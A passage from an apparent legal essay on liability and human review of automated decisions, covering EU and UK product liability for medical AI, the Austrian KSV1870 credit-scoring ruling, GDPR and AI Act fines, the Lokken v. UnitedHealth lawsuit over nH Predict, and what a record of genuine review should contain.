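Under the UK statement, the developer of a specialised tool may owe a duty of care directly to patients if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. A line in the manual telling the radiologist to check every result would probably not be enough. Developers of general-purpose models are much less likely to owe a duty for uses they could not foresee.

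A patient may not need to prove carelessness if the AI is part of a defective product. But the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. A scanner with built-in AI might qualify, but a chatbot that a doctor consults probably would not, according to Clyde & Co. The Law Commission, which reviews the law for England and Wales, plans to consider whether the Act should cover software.

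The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software as a product whether it runs on a hospital computer or in the cloud, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a wrong output is not automatically a defect. An AI system that misses 2% of bleeds may meet that standard, but one that misses 20% probably does not. The court can also consider how the system learns after its release.

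The patient must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the system was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the system breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm;
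- an obvious malfunction during normal or foreseeable use caused the damage.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The court then presumes what the patient has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Once the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems apply, a provider's failure to build in the required human oversight could probably count as a breach of safety requirements. This would give a hospital buying such a system a second reason to ask the provider for proof that staff can override it.

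The directive also prevents a manufacturer from citing the reviewer's mistake to reduce what it owes the patient. If a defect and a third party's mistake both cause the damage, the manufacturer remains liable in full. It may try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law, but the patient does not have to wait for that. The manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract. The patient's own fault can reduce her damages, but a patient undergoing a scan will rarely be at fault.

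The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a claimant whose benefits stop because of faulty software cannot use it just to recover the missing payments. Companies cannot claim under the directive, so the hotel has to rely on its contracts.

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. As with the Platform Work Directive, a person in a country that misses the deadline cannot normally rely on the directive itself against a private company. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, but member states may limit or remove this defence. A hospital or patient therefore needs to check the national statute, as well as when the product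 came onto the market. Older systems generally stay under the previous rules, though a substantial update can make a system count as a new product.

The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive but dropped it, as Mishcon de Reya notes. A negligence claim against a hospital or radiologist in the EU therefore still depends on national law.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to the failure may similarly protect the technology by absorbing the blame.

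Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, raises a similar objection about AI in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026). It warns in Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* that a clinician who rejects appropriate AI advice may be accused of negligence, while one who follows bad advice may become a "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim.

The objection is strongest where an organisation relies on a reviewer without making review possible. Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist 200 scans a day and the manual requires them to verify every AI result. If a patient is harmed, the hospital and the developer can both cite the radiologist's signature as evidence that the radiologist was responsible. The radiologist made the decision, but the hospital set the workload and the developer chose what appeared on the screen.

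NHS staff are less exposed financially than the phrase "liability sink" suggests. NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence claims over NHS care, including care that involves AI, and they still apply when employees use AI outside approved procedures. But indemnity does not protect a doctor's reputation or licence. HSJ (2026) reported that the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025, six of which it closed without an investigation, and another six in the first half of 2026. These numbers are small, but the regulator's guidance makes doctors responsible for the decisions they take with AI.

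Medical Protection wants Parliament to classify AI systems as products, much as the EU has done. Patients could then claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The change would not help where the software met reasonable safety standards and the hospital left no time to check it. Pulse reported that the health department has said it will review Medical Protection's recommendations.

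Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence* compares using AI to referring a patient to a specialist, rather than to supervising a junior doctor. This would make it easier for a clinician to rely on the output without repeating the work. The article suggests that hospitals could instead owe duties to audit, test and maintain their AI systems. The comparison is most convincing when the clinician has no practical way to check the output, and less so for a radiologist, who can look at the same scan.

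Another option in the same article is strict liability for healthcare providers. Patients would no longer have to find out who was careless, and hospitals would have a reason to measure errors. But the rule could discourage hospitals from using AI that makes care safer. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 40 bleeds in 1,000 and are negligent in 10 of those cases, while radiologists with AI miss only 30. If the hospital pays only for negligent mistakes without AI but for every mistake with it, it must compensate 30 patients with AI instead of 10 without it, although 10 fewer patients suffer harm.

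In our view, responsibility should match control. The radiologist should answer for mistakes that a competent colleague could have caught with the time and information available. The hospital should answer for the workload, the training and the choice of system, and the supplier for defects and for errors it knew reviewers could not easily detect. Courts can already move in this direction by asking what a reasonable person would have done in each position, and audit results can show whether review was realistic. The patient should still be able to recover in full from one of them, so that she does not lose money if they dispute their shares.

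An organisation can reduce the pressure on reviewers by adopting a rule such as "The hospital will not discipline a reviewer for a decision that turns out to be wrong, whether or not it agreed with the AI output, if the reviewer examined the case and recorded a reason." The rule cannot stop a patient from suing or a regulator from investigating, but it can prevent the employer from punishing disagreement with the AI more harshly than agreement.

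## What happens when the rule is broken

Liability helps an injured person only if she finds out that something went wrong and can bring a claim. Similarly, a subordination rule is enforceable only if someone can detect the breach, has standing (the right to take the matter to a court or regulator) and can obtain a remedy.

### Who can find out and complain

Suppose a benefits office requires an official to read each file before refusing a claim, and an official approves eighty refusals without reading the files. A claimant refused this way has standing because the refusal directly affects her. In the UK she can ask the office to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal, which can decide the claim afresh. But the refusal letter looks the same whether or not anyone read her file. She may win her appeal without learning of the breach, and the office then has little reason to change how it works.

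If a bank's software refuses someone a credit card, data protection law makes a breach easier to detect. Under the GDPR, the applicant can ask whether software made the decision and how it worked, and can complain to a regulator free of charge. A non-profit organisation can complain on her behalf and can compare many cases, which one applicant cannot do. The legal blog datenschutz notizen reports that noyb, an Austrian data protection group, coordinated access requests from 2,440 people about the credit agency CRIF and evaluated more than 40,000 query records.

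When the rule exists only in a contract, usually only the parties can enforce it. The hotel can sue its software provider if the purchasing agent skips an approval, although the hotel may need the provider's logs to notice. If the benefits office breaches OpenAI's requirement for human review, only OpenAI can enforce the requirement, and it may never find out about the breach. English law allows an outsider to enforce a term if the contract provides for it, so an office could give claimants the right to enforce a review clause in its contract with the provider.

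### What each remedy achieves

| Remedy | What it does for the person affected | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the decision aside | Removes the refusal and reopens her claim | The office may refuse her again after a real review, and other people's refusals stand |
| A regulator's ban | Stops the unlawful use of the system or of her data | She still has no contract or benefit, and no compensation |
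| A regulator's fine | Gives the organisation a reason to treat her better next time | The money goes to the state |
| Damages | Compensate her for the loss she can prove | The organisation may continue if paying is cheaper than reviewing |
| An injunction, a court order to do or stop something | Protects her from further breaches | It does not repair past harm, and someone has to check that the organisation obeys |
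| Termination of a contract | Lets a party leave | Outsiders get nothing, and claimants may wait longer if the office loses its software |

Damages are often small. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that the Bremen Regional Court awarded €1,000 to a man whose automated credit score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance.

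A contract claim may be worth nothing if the breach caused no loss, as when the hotel's agent buys £40,000 of beds without approval but the hotel needed them and the price was fair. The hotel could deal with this by agreeing a fixed sum in advance, such as £500 for each order the provider's software sends without the required approval. English courts enforce such terms unless the sum is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

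How readily a party can end a contract over a broken rule depends on its bargaining power. A hotel can easily change its software provider, but a supplier may hesitate to enforce a limit against a customer like the Pentagon, which excluded Anthropic after a dispute over such a limit.

### A refusal within a minute

In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), ruled on an energy supplier's refusal of a consumer, which had taken about a minute. On 17 October 2023 a firm acting for the consumer had applied online for an energy contract with the supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft. The consumer received an email welcoming him as a customer, followed at once by another refusing him because of his credit rating. The supplier's system had obtained his score, the RiskIndicator, from the credit agency KSV1870. According to the complaint, the score was 403. A later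 letter from the supplier suggested that its system automatically refused anyone who scored 400 or more.

The authority did not need to examine the software to find that no human had taken part. It listed what an employee would have had to do: check the application, query the database, decide and write the message. Nobody could do all of that in a minute, and the supplier had admitted that the process was automatic.

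KSV1870 argued that it only supplied information and that the energy company made the decision. As in SCHUFA, this argument failed because the score had largely determined the result. KSV1870 also said that the refusal came before the SCHUFA judgment, but the authority held that the court's reading of EU law applies to earlier events too. None of the exceptions in Article 22 applied, because KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer and no consent from him, and the trade regulations it relied on did not authorise automated decisions. The authority banned KSV1870, with immediate effect, from using his data to calculate credit scores for automated decisions without his consent.

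The consumer lost his Article 22 claim against the energy supplier. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month, and the authority accepted that the supplier needed automation to conclude contracts. The authority calculated that spending 30 minutes on each application would take 3,000 hours a month even with only 6,000 applications, which is the work of about 18 full-time employees. It also found that the supplier had met its duty to allow human intervention, because the supplier reconsidered his case after he complained and offered him a different tariff.

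We find the staffing calculation unpersuasive because it assumes people would check every application. If the software refused one applicant in ten, reviewing only the refusals would take 300 hours a month, less than the work of two full-time employees. The reasoning also favours companies that let their volume grow without hiring reviewers.

Both companies had breached their duties to inform the consumer, and the authority gave them four weeks to explain the score in terms an average person could understand. They had to disclose which data they used and how each item affected the result. These orders follow a February 2025 judgment of the EU's top court. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) describes the case, in which a mobile phone provider had refused a customer after an automated credit check. According to the Datenschutzbehörde's summary of the judgment, it might be enough to tell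 the person how far different data would have changed the result, but not to hand over a complex formula.

Almost two years after the refusal, the consumer had a right to an explanation and a ban that covered only his own data. By the time the supplier offered him another tariff, he had signed a less favourable contract with a competitor. The authority's orders did not compensate him for the difference, so he would have to claim it in court.

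A lawyer at noyb, which represented him, hopes the findings will help end such scoring across the industry. The law may still change. Westphal (2025), in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring*, reported that another Austrian dispute, between a consumer group and an online retailer, was going to the EU's top court.

### Fines under the GDPR and the AI Act

On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company. According to the authority's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings, and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when they asked. The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its procedures. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*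 reports that Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 over a similar failure.

Both fines were for failing to explain, not for using software to refuse customers. Regulators can enforce a duty to explain more easily than a duty to review, because they can read the company's reply and see whether it gives reasons. To find that a reviewer merely clicked "refuse", they need evidence of what the reviewer did.

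Article 99 of the EU AI Act will add fines for providers and deployers that breach their duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower figure, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. Giving a regulator incorrect or misleading information carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which could apply if a company exaggerates how carefully its staff review outputs.

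The Act's penalty rules have applied since August 2025, but regulators cannot fine anyone for breaching the oversight duties until those duties apply. Their start has been postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, or later for some systems already in use. Each member state decides how far regulators may fine public authorities, so a benefits office might face no fine. Anyone may report a suspected breach to the regulator, but the Act does not give claimants a right to damages. For now, the GDPR is more useful to most people in the EU.

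### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The plaintiffs in a US class action filed in November 2023 had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's health insurance for older people. Their agreements said that UnitedHealthcare's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on care, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth instead used a program called nH Predict to decide when to stop paying for care after a hospital stay.

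No court has found that this happened. Wendell Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, recounts the complaint's main example in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. By his account, Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the program's forecasts, and that patients had to pay up to $70,000 themselves.

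The "90% error rate" that many people attribute to nH Predict is an allegation too. The complaint bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody can tell from those figures how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, since patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

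UnitedHealth denies the allegations. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool that helps staff and patients plan care. It states that about 2,000 care coordinators may approve care, but only the roughly 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, may deny it, after reviewing the individual case. If that is accurate, the company had a subordination rule much like California's for health insurers, and the dispute would be about whether the physicians really made the decisions to deny care.

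The rulings so far settle only which claims may continue and what evidence the company must hand over. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the state-law claims. He let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith proceed, so the plaintiffs could still sue over the company's written promise.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to produce:

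- its policies and training on claims for care in skilled nursing facilities;
- documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions;
- records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors;
- documents from the internal board that reviewed its use of AI.

The order does not require UnitedHealth to hand over the source code, the underlying data or the medical guidelines. According to a 2024 Senate staff report cited in the order, UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and its program, nH Predict. But the order expressly leaves open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

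In September 2026 the case was still far from trial. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) notes that the court has not certified a class, so the plaintiffs cannot yet sue on behalf of other patients. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting certification and a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may move, because the court told the parties in its *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September to propose extensions. The plaintiffs also want an injunction. Georgetown Law lists the case with suits against Humana and Cigna that seek to stop insurers' claim-handling practices.

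### Proving that nobody judged

The plaintiffs in Lokken waited nearly 28 months for the March 2026 order. A patient knows that the insurer stopped paying, but the insurer holds the records of who opened the file and what their managers told them to do. A benefits claimant has the same problem. If the decision to refuse her claim carries an official's name, the office can show that a person took part, and she then has to show, using records she has never seen, that the official exercised no judgement.

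Under an ordinary contract, the person who alleges a breach normally has to prove it. European data protection law makes this easier by requiring an organisation to be able to show that it complies. Uber lost a case in Amsterdam partly because it could not show what its reviewers had done.

To win damages, a claimant must usually prove both the breach and that a real review would have changed the result. If officials had approved all 3,000 refusals in the audit example unread, a real review would have changed only about 105 of them, or 3.5%. A claimant who proves only that nobody read her file therefore has a weak claim for her lost benefits. She needs evidence about her own case, such as a letter showing that her job ended in March.

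A similar problem can arise when she asks a court only to set the refusal aside. In England, a court hearing a judicial review (a challenge to the lawfulness of a public decision) must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been substantially the same without the unlawful conduct. The rule avoids pointless repeat decisions, but it also lets an office neglect its own review of cases where the software is usually right.

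The Lokken plaintiffs have a way around this difficulty. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) describes one measure of loss as the extra premium patients paid for a review process they did not get. By this measure, everyone who paid for human decisions and did not receive them would have lost something, including patients whom a careful physician would also have refused. The alternative measure, compensation for the breach itself, may require more evidence about individual patients.

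UnitedHealth has responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar claims that a price filed with a regulator was too high. On 1 September 2026 the court allowed it to add this defence but did not decide whether the defence was valid. The premium theory would in any case be of little use to benefits claimants, because they pay nothing for the official's decision.

### A minimum record for one decision

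A useful record has to show whether the person who signed off on a particular case actually made a judgement about it. The table shows what such a record might contain for the claimant whose job ended in March.

| Entry | Signature only | Real review |
|---|---|---|
| The output, with the software version and the data used | "Refuse: income mismatch" | The same |
| When the official opened and decided the case | 09:14:02 and 09:14:09 | 10:02 and 10:11 |
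| Documents opened | None | Wage record and the claimant's letter |
| Choices on the screen | Approve | Grant, refuse or request evidence |
| The fact that settled the case, in the official's words | "Recommendation correct" | "Last wage paid on 28 March, no income since" |
| Decision | Refuse | Grant |
| When the letter went out | 09:10 | 10:15 |

The first column of results would persuade most judges. The official decided in seven seconds without opening anything, had no way to disagree, and approved a letter that the system had already sent. A real review can also end in a refusal, and the other entries would still show that it took place.

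The entry for the deciding fact also helps a tribunal decide whether review would have changed the result. If the entry shows that the office refused her because it believed she still had wages in May, the tribunal can check whether she did and, if she didn't, what she was owed. Without that entry, the tribunal has to guess which of several possible reasons mattered.

With the decision letter, the office should send the claimant the list of opened documents and the deciding fact. If her own letter isn't on the list, she can see at once, without a lawyer or a lawsuit, that nobody considered it. Officials should not be able to edit the full record, and a copy should go to someone outside the team, such as the internal auditor.

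The rule must also cover missing records, since otherwise an office with something to hide would do better to keep none. A statute or policy could provide: "If the office cannot produce the record, the decision counts as made without human review, and the office must show that a proper review would have reached the same result." The EU's Product Liability Directive similarly presumes that a product is defective when its manufacturer withholds evidence.

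Officials could still defeat such a record by opening every document and waiting a few minutes before clicking, because no log can show what someone was thinking. If a file looks plausible but the claimant still has doubts, a court would need evidence about the official's other decisions, such as giving identical reasons in hundreds of cases or often failing to catch planted errors.
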